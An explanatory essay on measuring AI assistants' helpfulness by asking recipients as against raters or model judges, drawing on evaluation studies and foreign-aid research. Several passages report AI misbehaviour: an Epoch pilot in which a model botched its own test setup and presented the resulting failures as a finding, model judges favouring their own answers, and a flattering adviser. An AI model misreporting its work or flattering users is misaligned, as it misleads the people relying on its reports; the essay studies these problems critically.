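# Measuring helpfulness by asking recipients rather than raters or judges

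## What helpfulness means and who can judge it

Companies that build AI assistants usually measure how helpful the answers are by having them scored. Some scores come from raters, people paid to grade answers to other people's requests. Others come from model judges, which are language models that developers prompt or train to grade another model's answers. Neither raters nor model judges had the problem that the answer was meant to help with.

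Foreign aid has had the same split for decades. Taxpayers and donors pay for it, agencies deliver it, and people elsewhere live with the result. For a long time, hardly anyone asked those people about the aid they received. When the Fritz Institute, a San Francisco nonprofit, sent interviewers to 3,700 tsunami survivors in India, Sri Lanka and Indonesia, the Stanford Social Innovation Review treated this as a departure from how researchers normally studied aid. The survivors had received high-heeled shoes, motorboats that local fishermen could not maintain, and bags of rice without pots or clean water for cooking.

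The recipient is the person whose need the help is meant to meet, such as a survivor in one of those villages or someone who asks an assistant a question on their own behalf. The provider is whoever funds, delivers or builds the help. A verdict is what anyone, recipient or not, says about how helpful it was.

Suppose a tenant gets a letter from her landlord saying that she owes two months' rent and must leave within fourteen days. She gives it to an assistant and asks how to answer. The assistant explains what the landlord is claiming and drafts a reply that disputes part of the sum and proposes a payment plan. She likes the draft and sends it. Six weeks later she still lives in the flat. Did the assistant help her?

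### Benefit is a difference

Benefit is the difference between how the recipient fares with the help and how they would have fared without it, and only one of these ever happens. If a tenant keeps her flat after an assistant helps her, the landlord may have been bluffing, and she might have stayed anyway. If she loses it, the assistant might still have helped, because without it she might have lost the flat sooner and with a court judgment against her.

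Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, set this out in a notation that statisticians still use. Call the person *u*, the help *t* and its absence *c*, and let *Y* be some measured state of the person's life, such as weeks in secure housing. Then *Y*ₜ(*u*) is the value with the help, *Y*c(*u*) is the value without it, and the effect of the help on that person is

*Y*ₜ(*u*) − *Y*c(*u*).

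Nobody can observe both terms for the same person. Holland called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. Researchers can still estimate the average effect by giving the help to some tenants, chosen at random, withholding it from others, and taking the difference between the two group averages. That difference does not show which tenants gained.

The other way around this problem is to assume what would have happened otherwise. In Holland's example, you flick a switch, the light comes on, and you assume the room would otherwise have stayed dark. People make such assumptions all the time, usually without trouble. A tenant who reports that the assistant saved her home is also making one. She saw what happened but is guessing what would have happened without the assistant, so the quality of her verdict depends heavily on that guess.

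Averages can also hide harm to some recipients. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments have an 80% survival rate, 30 percentage points higher than no treatment. But under Treatment 2, 10% of all patients die who would have lived untreated, whereas Treatment 1 kills no one. Richens and colleagues prove that the average difference always equals expected gains minus expected losses, which is 30 − 0 for Treatment 1 and 40 − 10 for Treatment 2. Survival statistics alone cannot distinguish the two treatments; doing so requires a causal model of who would have recovered untreated. Similarly, an assistant that saves many tenants from eviction but causes the eviction of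 a few who were never in danger could have the same average as a more cautious one.

Evaluators also have to specify what "without the help" means. The World Bank's *Research design for impact evaluation* has them compare what happened with an alternative scenario, which someone must choose. Richens and colleagues suggest using a placebo as the baseline for a drug, and standard clinical practice for a negligent medical decision. The choice can reverse the answer. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) gives the example of a waiter who gets no tip. The customer has harmed him if custom makes a tip the normal expectation, but has only failed to benefit him in a European country where nobody expects one. Our tenant could have ignored the letter, searched the web or called a free housing advice line. The assistant probably did her a lot of good compared with ignoring the letter, but it may have done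 none compared with a competent adviser on the phone. The natural baseline is what she would have done otherwise, but that varies from tenant to tenant and an evaluator will often have to guess it.

### Satisfaction, preference and answer quality

People who measure helpfulness mostly measure something easier to get at than benefit, such as satisfaction, preference or answer quality. Satisfaction is how pleased the recipient is, preference is which of two answers someone picks, and answer quality is how accurate, complete and clear an answer looks to someone who knows the subject. All three tend to go along with benefit, but not always. A faultless letter doesn't help a tenant whose landlord has already dropped the claim. A tenant who prefers the angrier of two drafts may lose her payment plan by sending it.

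*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its assistant, Claude, to behave, rejects the idea that helpfulness means pleasing the user. It asks Claude to attend to what the user is asking for, the goal behind it, standards the user would not think to mention, the user's right to run their own life, and their long-term wellbeing. For the tenant, these would be a reply to the letter, a secure home, a tone she would not be embarrassed to sign, her own say over whether to fight, and perhaps whether she can afford the flat at all. When she first sees the draft, she can check whether it answers the letter and has the right tone, but not much else. The list describes what Anthropic intends, and whether users end up better off has to be measured separately.

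### What each judge can see

Suppose a tenant asks a model for help with a letter to her landlord. A rater sees the request and the answer. A good rater also has time to check the law, which the tenant may not, but doesn't know that the landlord is her uncle, that she lost the receipts, or whether she ever sent the letter. A model judge can assess far more answers for the same money and may draw on more housing law than most raters know, but it works from the same text and lacks the same facts about her situation.

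The provider has the broadest view of the help it gives, but also the most reason to judge it favorably. An AI company can examine a great many conversations, and an aid agency knows what it bought, what it cost and where it went. Both also need to show success. Easterly (2002), in *The Cartel of Good Intentions*, points out that an aid agency that admits a past failure puts its next budget at risk.

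The recipient knows what the need was, whether the answer fitted it and whether they acted on it. An immediate verdict, given during or just after the help, is mostly about the answer, while a delayed verdict, given once the recipient has acted and seen what followed, can also cover the consequences. Recipients may also notice things that no single project's staff can see. *Time to Listen*, by Anderson, Brown and Jean, draws on conversations that organisations held with almost 6,000 people in 20 aid-receiving countries between 2005 and 2009. Many of these people had watched one agency after another come through over the years and could describe the cumulative effect.

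The remaining option is to measure an outcome instead of asking for anyone's opinion. An outcome is a state of the recipient's life or work, such as income, health or a finished task. Court records, for example, show whether the tenant was evicted, whatever anyone thinks of the letter. To tell whether the letter benefited her, an evaluator has to compare that outcome with what would have happened without it. The evaluator also has to choose which outcome to measure, and one who measures whether she is still in the flat assumes that staying was good for her.

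Developers use judges' verdicts to train assistants as well as to grade them. In a common method, raters compare pairs of answers, the developer trains a reward model to predict which answer raters will favour, and further training makes the assistant more likely to give answers with high predicted scores. Models now do part of the judging. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude critiques and revises its own answers during training using its constitution, so that Anthropic does not rely solely on human feedback. Whether the judge is a person or a model, its blind spots affect the assistant's answers. If raters cannot tell a letter that keeps a tenant housed from one that merely reads well, training on their verdicts does not favour the letter that keeps the tenant housed.

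### Four cases where the judges disagree

Recipients may be unable to tell whether a vaccine helped them, because when it works, nothing happens. *How is the economic assessment of vaccines performed today?* raises the problem of measuring such a benefit. Suppose 2 in 100 vaccinated children would otherwise have caught the disease. The parents of all 100 remember a sore arm and a morning off work. "It made no difference" is true for 98 of them and badly wrong for the other two, but no one can tell which two. Waiting a year before asking does not help, and neither does examining any one child, who is healthy and probably would have been anyway. Only a comparison between vaccinated and unvaccinated groups, or a provider who has read the results, can give the right answer. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose described a general form of this problem, the prevention paradox, in which a measure brings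 large benefits to a population but little to each person who takes part. *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* notes that public support for such measures may be weak as a result. The same difficulty arises when an assistant talks a tenant out of signing away her rights, since she never experiences the trouble she avoided.

Flattery leads to the opposite error, in which recipients rate the help too highly. Suppose a shopkeeper describes his plan for a second shop to an adviser, who admires it. He enjoys the conversation, comes back every week and borrows against his house. If asked right away, he would mistakenly rate the adviser as very helpful. A provider that counts return visits makes the same mistake. A rater has a better chance of noticing the flattery because their own pride isn't at stake, though a warm and fluent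 answer can win over a rater too. Askell and colleagues class flattery with manipulation as corrosive, and warn that technology can easily serve people's short-term interests while harming their long-term ones. The shopkeeper's accounts will eventually show the loss, and he may then correct his rating if he blames the adviser rather than the economy.

A provider can misjudge whether a food parcel helped. Suppose an agency spends $40 to buy a parcel and get it to a family, and the family sells it for $15 to buy medicine. The agency records a family fed if it counts parcels delivered, but a failure if it checks what the family ate. The family tells a neighbour that the parcel helped, and is right, because it got $15 worth of medicine. But the family cannot see that the agency spent $40. CaLP (2020), a report by the Cash Learning Partnership, asks readers in its foreword to imagine arriving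 in a displacement camp and choosing between boxes of what an agency thinks they need and money to spend as they see fit. The foreword favours the money, provided there is a market to spend it in. An expert panel whose conclusions the Center for Global Development published similarly concluded that cash, where appropriate, can bring aid closer to what people need and further from what agencies are equipped to hand out.

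In another version of the tenant's case, the assistant tells her that the landlord's figure is correct, that she would lose a dispute, and that she should offer repayment today. She wanted an ally and rates the answer poorly, but a rater who knows housing law rightly rates it highly. Three months later she is still in the flat and may have changed her mind. But the hearing she would have lost never took place, so she may just as easily still believe she should have fought. A single outcome can also mislead, because the same sound advice would have looked like a mistake if the landlord had refused the offer out of spite.

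### The missing correction in aid

When a bakery sells bad bread, its customers go elsewhere, and the baker soon finds out without running a survey. Easterly (2006), in *Planners versus Searchers in Foreign Aid*, argues that aid lacks this feedback because it is "neither a democracy nor a free market". Buyers can return a faulty product and voters can complain to a politician who wants their vote, but people who receive aid can neither withhold payment from the agency nor vote it out.

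*The institutional economics of foreign aid* (Martens, Mummert and colleagues, 2001) describes a broken information feedback loop in foreign aid. The people an aid agency is meant to help live in a different country from the taxpayers who fund it. Recipients can see how well the agency performs but cannot cut its funding when it performs badly, and the taxpayers who could cut it cannot see how it performs. Without feedback from recipients, agencies respond to other signals. Superiors can easily check whether an official has committed and spent a budget, but find it hard to check what the spending achieved, so careers come to depend on spending. Consultants and suppliers in the donor country have both first-hand information and votes, so their interests count for more than they should.

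Easterly's 2002 essay describes a poor man in Ethiopia who wants someone to fix the pothole outside his house. His request has to go through civil society groups, his own government and many international lenders and donors before any money comes back for the road. He doesn't know whom to complain to, and he can't switch to a competitor because the agencies coordinate instead of competing. Easterly proposes vouchers that poor people could spend on the aid services they choose and withhold from the others.

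This diagnosis is open to question because Martens and colleagues admit that they had almost no data on behaviour inside agencies and offer theory with illustrations, and Easterly writes as a polemicist. Still, its basic structure is hard to dispute. Martens and colleagues also add a caution that enthusiasts for asking recipients tend to omit. They argue that even with a working channel, recipients' views would probably be biased, because recipients do not pay for what they get and may not want what the donors want.

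Markets also have a limit, which matters more for assistants than for aid. Customers stay or leave based on their own judgment, which can be wrong. People can judge a bakery's bread by tasting it, but the flattering adviser would do very well in a free market, at least until the shopkeeper went bankrupt. Users who dislike one assistant can try another, so AI companies get better feedback from users than aid organizations get from recipients, but that feedback is much more reliable about satisfaction than about benefit. Sometimes the payer and the user are also different people, as when a business provides an assistant to its own customers. If the tenant's assistant came with her landlord's rent-payment app, the landlord would be the customer.

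### Asking on someone else's behalf

When a doctor asks an assistant which of two drugs is safer for a patient with failing kidneys, the doctor is the user, but the patient is the recipient because the need is the patient's. The doctor's judgment of the answer is still useful, since the doctor understands the pharmacology and will see how the patient does, but it is secondhand because the doctor doesn't take the drug. If the same doctor asks for help tidying up a lecture, the doctor is both the user and the recipient.

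Askell and colleagues typically use "helpfulness" to mean helpfulness towards Claude's "principals", the parties whose instructions it should give weight to: Anthropic, the businesses that deploy it, and users. Claude should also care about other people's wellbeing, but it does not act on their behalf. By this definition, an assistant used by a doctor helps the doctor, and the patient is a third party. The definition is sensible for deciding whose instructions an assistant should follow, but it is a poor guide to whom to ask afterwards whether the assistant helped, because it leaves out people like the patient.

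Aid has a bigger version of the same problem. Svensson (2006) observes in *The institutional economics of foreign aid* that official aid is largely a relationship between governments. The money for a rural clinic may go to a health ministry, and the ministry may be delighted with it while a household two hours away finds the clinic locked. Martens and colleagues describe a chain that runs from taxpayers through politicians, an aid agency and perhaps a contractor to the receiving government. The ministry is one more agent in that chain acting for somebody else, so its judgment should be counted with the provider's rather than the household's. That holds even when the aid pays to train the ministry's own staff, because they are being trained to serve the household. Ministries are much easier to ask than households, however, because they answer letters and attend meetings.

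## How raters and model judges score helpfulness, and how far users agree

A developer can easily collect thousands of verdicts from raters and model judges before any user has seen the answers. How closely those verdicts match what users would say depends partly on the scoring method.

### What a rater does

A rater given the request from the tenant with the eviction letter would see her message, two draft replies and guidelines on what to reward, such as accuracy and covering the whole request, and what to mark down, such as padding. The rater would read both drafts, pick one, perhaps record how much better it is, and move on to the next request without anyone contacting the tenant.

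Other schemes have raters score each answer separately. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) describes one at Amazon Web Services. Nine language models gave 5,364 answers to 596 prompts, and three trained in-house raters scored each answer on six qualities. They rated helpfulness on a seven-point scale, and the guidelines defined it as how useful and supportive the answer is "for most users".

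So the rater has to guess about the range of people who might send the same message. If the tenant's landlord is her uncle, the best letter for her may be unusually gentle, and a conscientious rater would mark it down because most tenants aren't writing to an uncle. It is hard to see what else the guidelines could ask for, but a high score then means the answer would suit a typical person who sent those words.

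The Amazon team mixed deliberately damaged answers into the task and removed raters who kept missing the damage. It also had more experienced annotators score 210 of the answers, and the raters matched them 91% of the time on average. These checks show that the raters applied the guidelines as the company intended, but not whether the guidelines capture what the people who wrote the prompts wanted.

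Even trained raters disagreed a good deal. Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure of agreement, is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. It was 0.47 for helpfulness and averaged 0.28 over the six qualities, although all three raters gave the same score 81% of the time. Alpha can be this low despite frequent agreement because most of the answers scored well. Two people who each gave top marks to a random 90% of answers, without reading any of them, would agree 82% of the time, and alpha corrects for that kind of agreement. The raters mostly agreed that the answers were good but agreed much less about which ones were weak, which is mainly what a developer needs to know to improve an assistant.

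### Turning choices into scores

When raters choose between pairs, the developer ends up with a pile of choices and has to turn them into scores. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. It gives every answer a score *r* and assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))).

If the two scores are equal, the probability is 50%. Suppose ten raters compare the tenant's two drafts and seven choose draft A. The scores that fit best are those for which the formula gives 0.7. Writing *d* for the gap between the scores,

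exp(−*d*) = 0.3 / 0.7 ≈ 0.43, so *d* = ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85.

A 90% preference corresponds to a gap of about 2.2. Gaps also add up, so if raters prefer A to B 70% of the time and B to a third draft C 70% of the time, A is about 1.69 above C. The formula then predicts that 84% of raters would choose A over C, even if nobody has compared the two.

A reward model can score answers that no rater has seen. To train it, the developer adjusts it until its scores make the raters' choices as probable as possible.

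Only the differences between the reward model's scores are meaningful. Adding 100 to every score changes none of the preference probabilities, so no score stands for "no help at all", the baseline that any measure of benefit needs. Even if the tenant would be evicted faster with either draft than with none, one draft still wins the comparison, and the reward model learns to score it higher.

A gap of 0.85 can also have different causes. Draft A may be slightly better for everyone, but raters find it hard to tell. Or seven tenants in ten may need a firm letter and three a gentle one, and the raters split according to which tenant they pictured. The formula gives the same gap in both cases. Unless the request contains a clue about which kind of tenant is asking, training favours the firm letter for all ten.

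The size of the gap also doesn't reflect what is at stake. The gap is large when every rater notices a misspelt name, but small when only a few notice a legal mistake that would make the tenant lose her flat. If the draft with the legal mistake reads better, raters may prefer it overall.

### What a model judge does

A model judge receives a prompt instead of the screen a rater sees. The prompt contains the user's request, the answer, a description of the scale and often a rubric, which is a list of things to reward or penalise. The judge writes a score, usually with a short explanation.

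In *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025), a judge scores how well assistants support users' agency, meaning their capacity to shape their own future. An assistant does well if, for instance, it asks clarifying questions or leaves big decisions to the user. Supporting agency is different from helpfulness and sometimes conflicts with it, but a judge scores helpfulness in the same way.

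In the example, a statistics student has noticed that a measure of how well her model fits keeps falling as she adds variables. She asks the assistant to walk her through the reason without directly explaining it. The judge starts from 10 points. It takes off 7 if the assistant gives the final answer, 5 if the method leaves the student nothing to think about, 4 if there are no guiding questions, 4 if necessary background is missing, 2 if there is no pointer to further learning and 2 if the explanation is confusing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered with questions and suggested an experiment, and kept all 10 points. The older Claude 3 Haiku explained the reason directly. Its deductions came to 18, so it got zero, the lowest possible score.

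The rubric determines much of the score here. Sturgeon and colleagues decided that giving away the answer is three and a half times as bad as a confusing explanation, and the judge applied that weighting. This helps to explain why judges are so consistent. When the researchers reworded the start of the rubric or shuffled the deductions, the scores barely changed, with alphas of around 0.9. Agreement between models from different companies, given the same rubric, was between 0.72 and 0.80.

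The student was fictional. One model wrote her question and checked that it was suitable, and another scored the answers. This makes the benchmark cheap to extend, but there is no recipient to ask whether the answer helped.

### What a check against raters shows

Developers usually test a judge by comparing its scores with people's. Sturgeon and colleagues had 468 online workers assess 900 of the answers, with about five assessments per answer. The judge, OpenAI's o3, agreed with the workers' mean score more closely (an alpha of 0.583) than individual workers agreed with the mean of the other workers (0.320).

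Sturgeon and colleagues tended to side with the judge when they reviewed its disagreements with the workers, and they suggest that the workers may have lacked knowledge or time. That may well be right, but they had also written the rubric and would naturally side with whoever followed it most closely.

A model judge can match the average rating without matching any individual worker. If half the workers give an answer 2 and the other half give it 8, a judge that scores it 5 matches the mean but is three points away from every worker. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?* (2025) compared 13 models with 677 people who rated how private various texts were. Its results were promising for the use of judges, but it concluded that capturing a general notion of privacy is very different from representing what individuals think.

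Researchers can also reuse a single check of a model judge for years. The 2024 benchmark PrivacyLens tests whether assistants can do everyday jobs such as answering email without leaking private information. It compared its judge, a small Mistral model, with four human annotators. Kappa, which like alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.82 over 153 cases for leaks and 0.56 over 50 cases for helpfulness. *PrivAct* (2026), which presents a method for training assistants to protect privacy, uses the same judge and cites that check as its validation. It reports that its own method is 90.7% helpful and a rival 91.6%. Given the weaker agreement on helpfulness, it is hard to say whether a difference of 0.9 points means anything. The paper's main claim is about privacy, where the check was much stronger.

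The annotators stood in for people who use an assistant to answer their email, and the judge stood in for the annotators. The 0.56 measures how well the judge matches the annotators. The check did not test whether either matches the users.

### Judges that favour their own answers

Model judges also have biases that a single agreement figure doesn't show. Spiliopoulou and colleagues list several that earlier researchers had found, including a preference for longer answers and sensitivity to the order of the two answers being compared. A developer can correct for order effects by running every comparison twice with the answers swapped. It is harder to correct for a judge's preference for its own answers, because those answers may be better.

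Spiliopoulou and colleagues tackled this by treating their trained raters' scores as the measure of quality and looking for any bonus left over. Simplified a little, their regression is

judge's score = constant + β × raters' score + γ (if the judge wrote the answer) + λ (if another model from the same family wrote it).

In their example, β = 0.8 and γ = 0.25. If raters score the judge's own answer and a competitor's answer at 0.5 each, the judge gives its own 0.65 and the competitor's 0.40.

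In the real data, the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers a bonus. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also gave one to answers from other models in their own families. Two older Claude models showed almost no bias towards themselves, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. All of these judges are old models by now.

The method depends heavily on the raters' judgment. If GPT-4o, as judge, noticed a real merit in its own answers that the raters missed, the regression would count it as bias. Still, a company that trains an assistant with its own model as the judge has reason to worry that scores may rise because the answers increasingly resemble the judge's own, while users could be no better off.

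### Asking people to imagine they are the user

Wu, Kaushik and colleagues (2025), in *User Perceptions vs. Proxy LLM Judges*, had GPT-5 respond to 90 PrivacyLens scenarios and asked people who might plausibly use an assistant for such tasks to rate the responses. The 94 participants, all adults in the United States, each read five scenarios and said whether the response did the task, how helpful it was, whether they would use it, and how well it respected privacy. At least five people rated each response. Five model judges, including GPT-5 itself, filled in the same survey five times each.

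Participants mostly liked the responses. In 92% of evaluations they said that the response completed the task, in 87% that it was helpful, and in 84% that they would use it. But they often disagreed about particular responses, with an overall alpha of 0.36. In a fifth of the scenarios, one participant gave the highest possible rating for whether they would use the response and another gave the lowest. The five model judges agreed with each other more, at 0.78. All the participants who saw a scenario gave the same helpfulness score only 6% of the time, whereas Qwen-3 gave the same score in all five of its runs 99% of the time.

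Wu and colleagues then checked whether the judges' scores at least tracked those of the average participant. For each question, they correlated each judge's average score with the participants' average across the 90 scenarios. The correlations ranged from 0.24 to 0.68, depending on the judge and the question. Pooling all 25 judge scores for each scenario still gave only weak to moderate correlations.

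Some of that shortfall arises because the average of five people who disagree is itself unreliable. If the reliability of one participant is 0.36, a standard formula puts the reliability of the average of five at roughly 5 × 0.36 / (1 + 4 × 0.36), or 0.74. Even a perfect judge could then expect a correlation of at most about 0.86, the square root of that reliability. The best result was 0.68, and many were far lower, so the judges were missing something about the average as well as about the spread.

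The model judges missed some obvious problems. In one scenario, the assistant has to reply on behalf of John to his friend Emily, who has asked for tips on finding a job. GPT-5's draft was instead about a third friend, Alex, and his upcoming interview. Four of the five participants noticed that this didn't answer Emily, but all five judges rated it helpful in all 25 runs. In another scenario, every participant flagged credit card details as sensitive, while the Mistral judge wrote that the scenario contained no explicitly sensitive information of that kind.

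Other disagreements had no obvious right answer. One draft email included a temporary password. Two participants accepted this, but others thought a temporary password should never go in an email. Wu and colleagues recommend separating tasks that have a correct answer, where consistency is desirable, from tasks that depend on preference, where any single score will misrepresent someone.

However, the participants were raters whom the researchers asked to imagine a need, rather than real users. None of them knew Emily, and saying that you would send an email is easier than sending it. It would be odd if the real John agreed with the judges more than the participants did, but the study doesn't rule it out.

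### When readers miss what specialists see

In the John and Emily case, ordinary readers caught an error that the judges missed. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, found the opposite in emotional support. Suppose someone writes that her sister ignored her message out of selfishness. A reply can soothe ("that must have hurt"), reframe ("could she have been at work?") or endorse ("she does sound selfish"). Endorsing may feel supportive while strengthening the interpretation that is making her miserable.

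The researchers had GPT-5.6 reply to about 3,000 Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice. It answered each post three times, once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Two model judges, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, scored the replies for soothing, reframing and endorsing, using a detailed rubric the team had developed with a clinical psychologist. The friend and therapist replies both soothed more than the default replies. The friend replies also endorsed more and reframed less than the default, and the therapist replies did the reverse.

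Two annotators from a university counselling programme then scored 60 of the replies. A group of 94 adults with no such training scored those and 30 more, using a simplified version of the same rubric. The agreement between the different kinds of evaluator looked like this:

| Who is compared | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trained annotator with the other | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
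| Trained annotators' average with Qwen | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Trained annotators' average with Claude | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Trained annotators' average with lay average | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| One lay person with another | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.08 |

Lay raters hardly agreed about endorsing. Of the 30 instances that both trained annotators had marked, a majority of the lay raters spotted 18, even though the rubric told them to look for endorsing. They also missed the difference between the replies in their overall ratings. On a scale from 0 to 4, they rated the friend's replies 2.87 for helpfulness, the therapist's 2.78 and the default ones 2.73. A developer who looked only at those ratings would conclude that it made no difference which kind of reply people got.

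The result is less solid than it may look. The two trained annotators' agreement on endorsing was only 0.40, with a confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.64, and there were only 30 instances. The judges appear to do better partly because they are compared with the annotators' average, which is steadier than either annotator alone. Endorsing is also sometimes right, since the sister may really be selfish. Chi and colleagues didn't measure how anybody felt after reading the replies.

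Despite the title, the lay participants weren't users. They read about strangers' troubles, and no one asked the people who had written the posts. A poster might be quicker to notice endorsement because she knows the people involved, or slower because she wanted agreement. The second seems more likely, but that is a guess.

The judges did much better here than in the privacy study, possibly because the researchers asked them a different kind of question. Wu and colleagues asked for an overall opinion, while Chi and colleagues asked whether the reply contained specific behaviours described in the rubric. Judges may be better at spotting defined behaviours than at deciding whether an answer is useful to the person who gets it. But the studies differ in too many other ways, including the age of the models, to settle this.

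### Letting the rater see what the user said next

Some older work gave raters a little of what the user knows. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems* (Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke, 2024) used 100 conversations in which someone asks for a film recommendation and gets one. Crowdworkers scored the recommendations on a 100-point slider for relevance, usefulness, interest and quality of explanation. One group saw only the request and the recommendation, while a different group also saw the user's next message.

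The user's next message can show that a relevant suggestion was no use, for example if the user writes "I have already watched that". Workers who couldn't see this message tended to give similar scores for relevance and usefulness. Workers who could see it distinguished between the two, and their usefulness scores followed the user's reaction. They also agreed with each other more, especially when the original request was vague or had several parts. A language model's scores for the same conversations changed too when it saw the message, but mainly for interest and relevance.

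The two groups were different people, so no rater changed their own score. Siro and colleagues also told the second group to use the user's next message when judging usefulness, so part of the shift reflects workers following instructions. That message is also only a first reaction, from someone who hasn't watched the film yet. Still, raters who saw this one extra message judged usefulness differently, which suggests that those who didn't see it had been guessing a good deal.

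*Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee et al., 2022) introduced HALIE, a framework that separates first-person from third-party evaluation. Participants worked with language models on five kinds of task, including crosswords and question answering. Models that did better on standard non-interactive tests did not always do better when people used them. The models in the study are long obsolete. The researchers also assigned the tasks, so participants' needs were partly artificial, though they did have to finish the crossword.

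### When the grader wanted the work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has come closer to a recipient's verdict by testing models on its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported the first full round in October. The tasks were ones Epoch does regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and the models had to meet the standards Epoch applies to employees. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) lists 11 tasks and six models.

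The top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average, but Hong and colleagues point out that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of those pieces of work if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit for the models it was testing so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models, and a rater who saw only the write-up could easily have believed it.

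Epoch had also dropped one task from the test, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable one on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work, which is a stronger endorsement than a high score because Epoch has to use the charts.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six newer models, which Epoch again graded by hand. None met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on the index Epoch compiles from benchmark results. The mismatch was milder in the October round, when GPT-6 Astra was ahead of Fable 5.1 on the index and level with it on Epoch's tasks.

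The November models also preferred their own output to better human work, the same weakness that Spiliopoulou and colleagues measured in much older models. Using a November model as the grader would therefore have been risky.

Epoch knows what its charts are for and has to fix the ones that come out wrong, so it is better placed than a rater to judge helpfulness. But the tasks were still a test graded against a list of requirements, and Epoch is one organisation with fairly specialised work. In October there were only 11 tasks, so a couple of unusual ones could move an average by several points. The 17-point gap is good evidence that a model's benchmark standing can differ from its usefulness to a particular customer, but weaker evidence about which model would suit a different customer.

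The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety developed with Scale Labs, takes the more usual approach of asking evaluators rather than recipients. It gives AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture and video. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work and judge whether a client would accept it. The professional's work is a good benchmark, but the evaluators are still predicting the verdict of a client who never sees the AI's result.

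### Why developers still rely on raters and judges

Cost is the obvious reason. Wu and colleagues paid each participant $10 for about 47 minutes, or $2 and nine minutes per response. HumanAgencyBench has 3,000 test questions and covers 25 models, so there are 75,000 answers to score. At the same rate, getting one person's opinion of each answer would cost $150,000 and take nearly 12,000 hours. Agreement was so low that one opinion per answer would not be enough. Finding people who had actually needed each answer would cost far more. A model judge can repeat all the scoring whenever a new assistant comes out.

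Raters and model judges can also catch mistakes before release. The tenant can report that a letter got her evicted only after it has happened. A housing lawyer or a well-instructed model judge reading the draft first could notice that it admits to a debt she disputes, and the letter could be corrected before she sends it. For dangerous mistakes, this is a decisive advantage that asking users afterwards can't replace.

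Users may also lack the expertise to judge an answer. A tenant facing eviction may not know housing law, and in Chi and colleagues' study, people without training missed 12 of the 30 cases that both trained annotators saw. Users can be wrong even about their own work, as some programmers were about whether AI had sped them up. Users also normally see only one answer, while raters can see several side by side, so the tenant may be pleased with her letter because she doesn't know that a much better one was available.

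Raters differ in how much relevant expertise they have. Sturgeon and colleagues say that crowdworkers are not a source of ground truth, and would like teachers to evaluate answers meant to help people learn. Much of the low agreement in these studies comes from members of the public who spent a few minutes on an unfamiliar subject, so it is weak evidence of how well a panel of housing lawyers would judge the tenant's letter.

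Consistent scoring also helps a developer tell whether a small change to an assistant improved its answers. If a scorer's standards drift from one day to the next, the drift will hide the difference. Judges that repeat themselves almost exactly can detect it, but they repeat their mistakes just as exactly. Twenty-five runs that all approve of the wrong email to Emily are repeating a single error, even though their agreement looks like overwhelming evidence. Adding more runs doesn't help, and adding other models helps only if they make different mistakes.

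A rater or model judge can answer some questions about the tenant's letter better than she can, such as whether it gives the right notice period. Thumbs-up buttons and public voting sites ask users, so they are not much use for checking that. But whether she should fight her landlord or settle depends on how much she wants to stay, what she can afford and what he is like, and a model judge has only the few lines she typed.

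## What aid providers believe and what recipients report

Aid workers can know much more about the people they help than a rater knows about the tenant. Many work in the same towns and camps and can see what happened to last month's delivery. Yet aid workers and recipients disagree on several important questions, and the aid workers usually give the higher score. This suggests that distance isn't the only reason judges and recipients disagree.

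### Asking both sides

In 2016 more than 30 donors and aid agencies signed the Grand Bargain, an agreement to reform emergency aid and make it more responsive to the people it serves. Ground Truth Solutions, which specialises in asking people in crises about the aid they get, then set out to check on progress with the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Ground Truth Solutions' *The Grand Bargain* (2018) covers the first round of surveys, in six countries between November 2016 and December 2017. In these surveys, 3,697 aid recipients and 1,942 aid agency staff answered on a scale from 1 (most negative) to 5.

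One question was whether aid reaches the people who need it most. The average answers were:

| Country | Recipients | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| Haiti | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| Iraq | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| Lebanon | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| Somalia | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| Uganda | 3.2 | 4.3 |

Staff were more positive than recipients in every country. The gap was smallest in Somalia, but that may partly reflect the survey method. Interviewers there phoned people from a list of recipients, while elsewhere they met people face to face, and Ground Truth Solutions suspects this helps explain why Somali answers were so favourable.

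The two groups also answered differently worded questions. Recipients said whether aid goes "to those who need it most", and staff said whether aid funds go "where they are most needed". Someone could reasonably answer no to the first and yes to the second if the money goes to the poorest province but the parcels then go to the village head's relatives.

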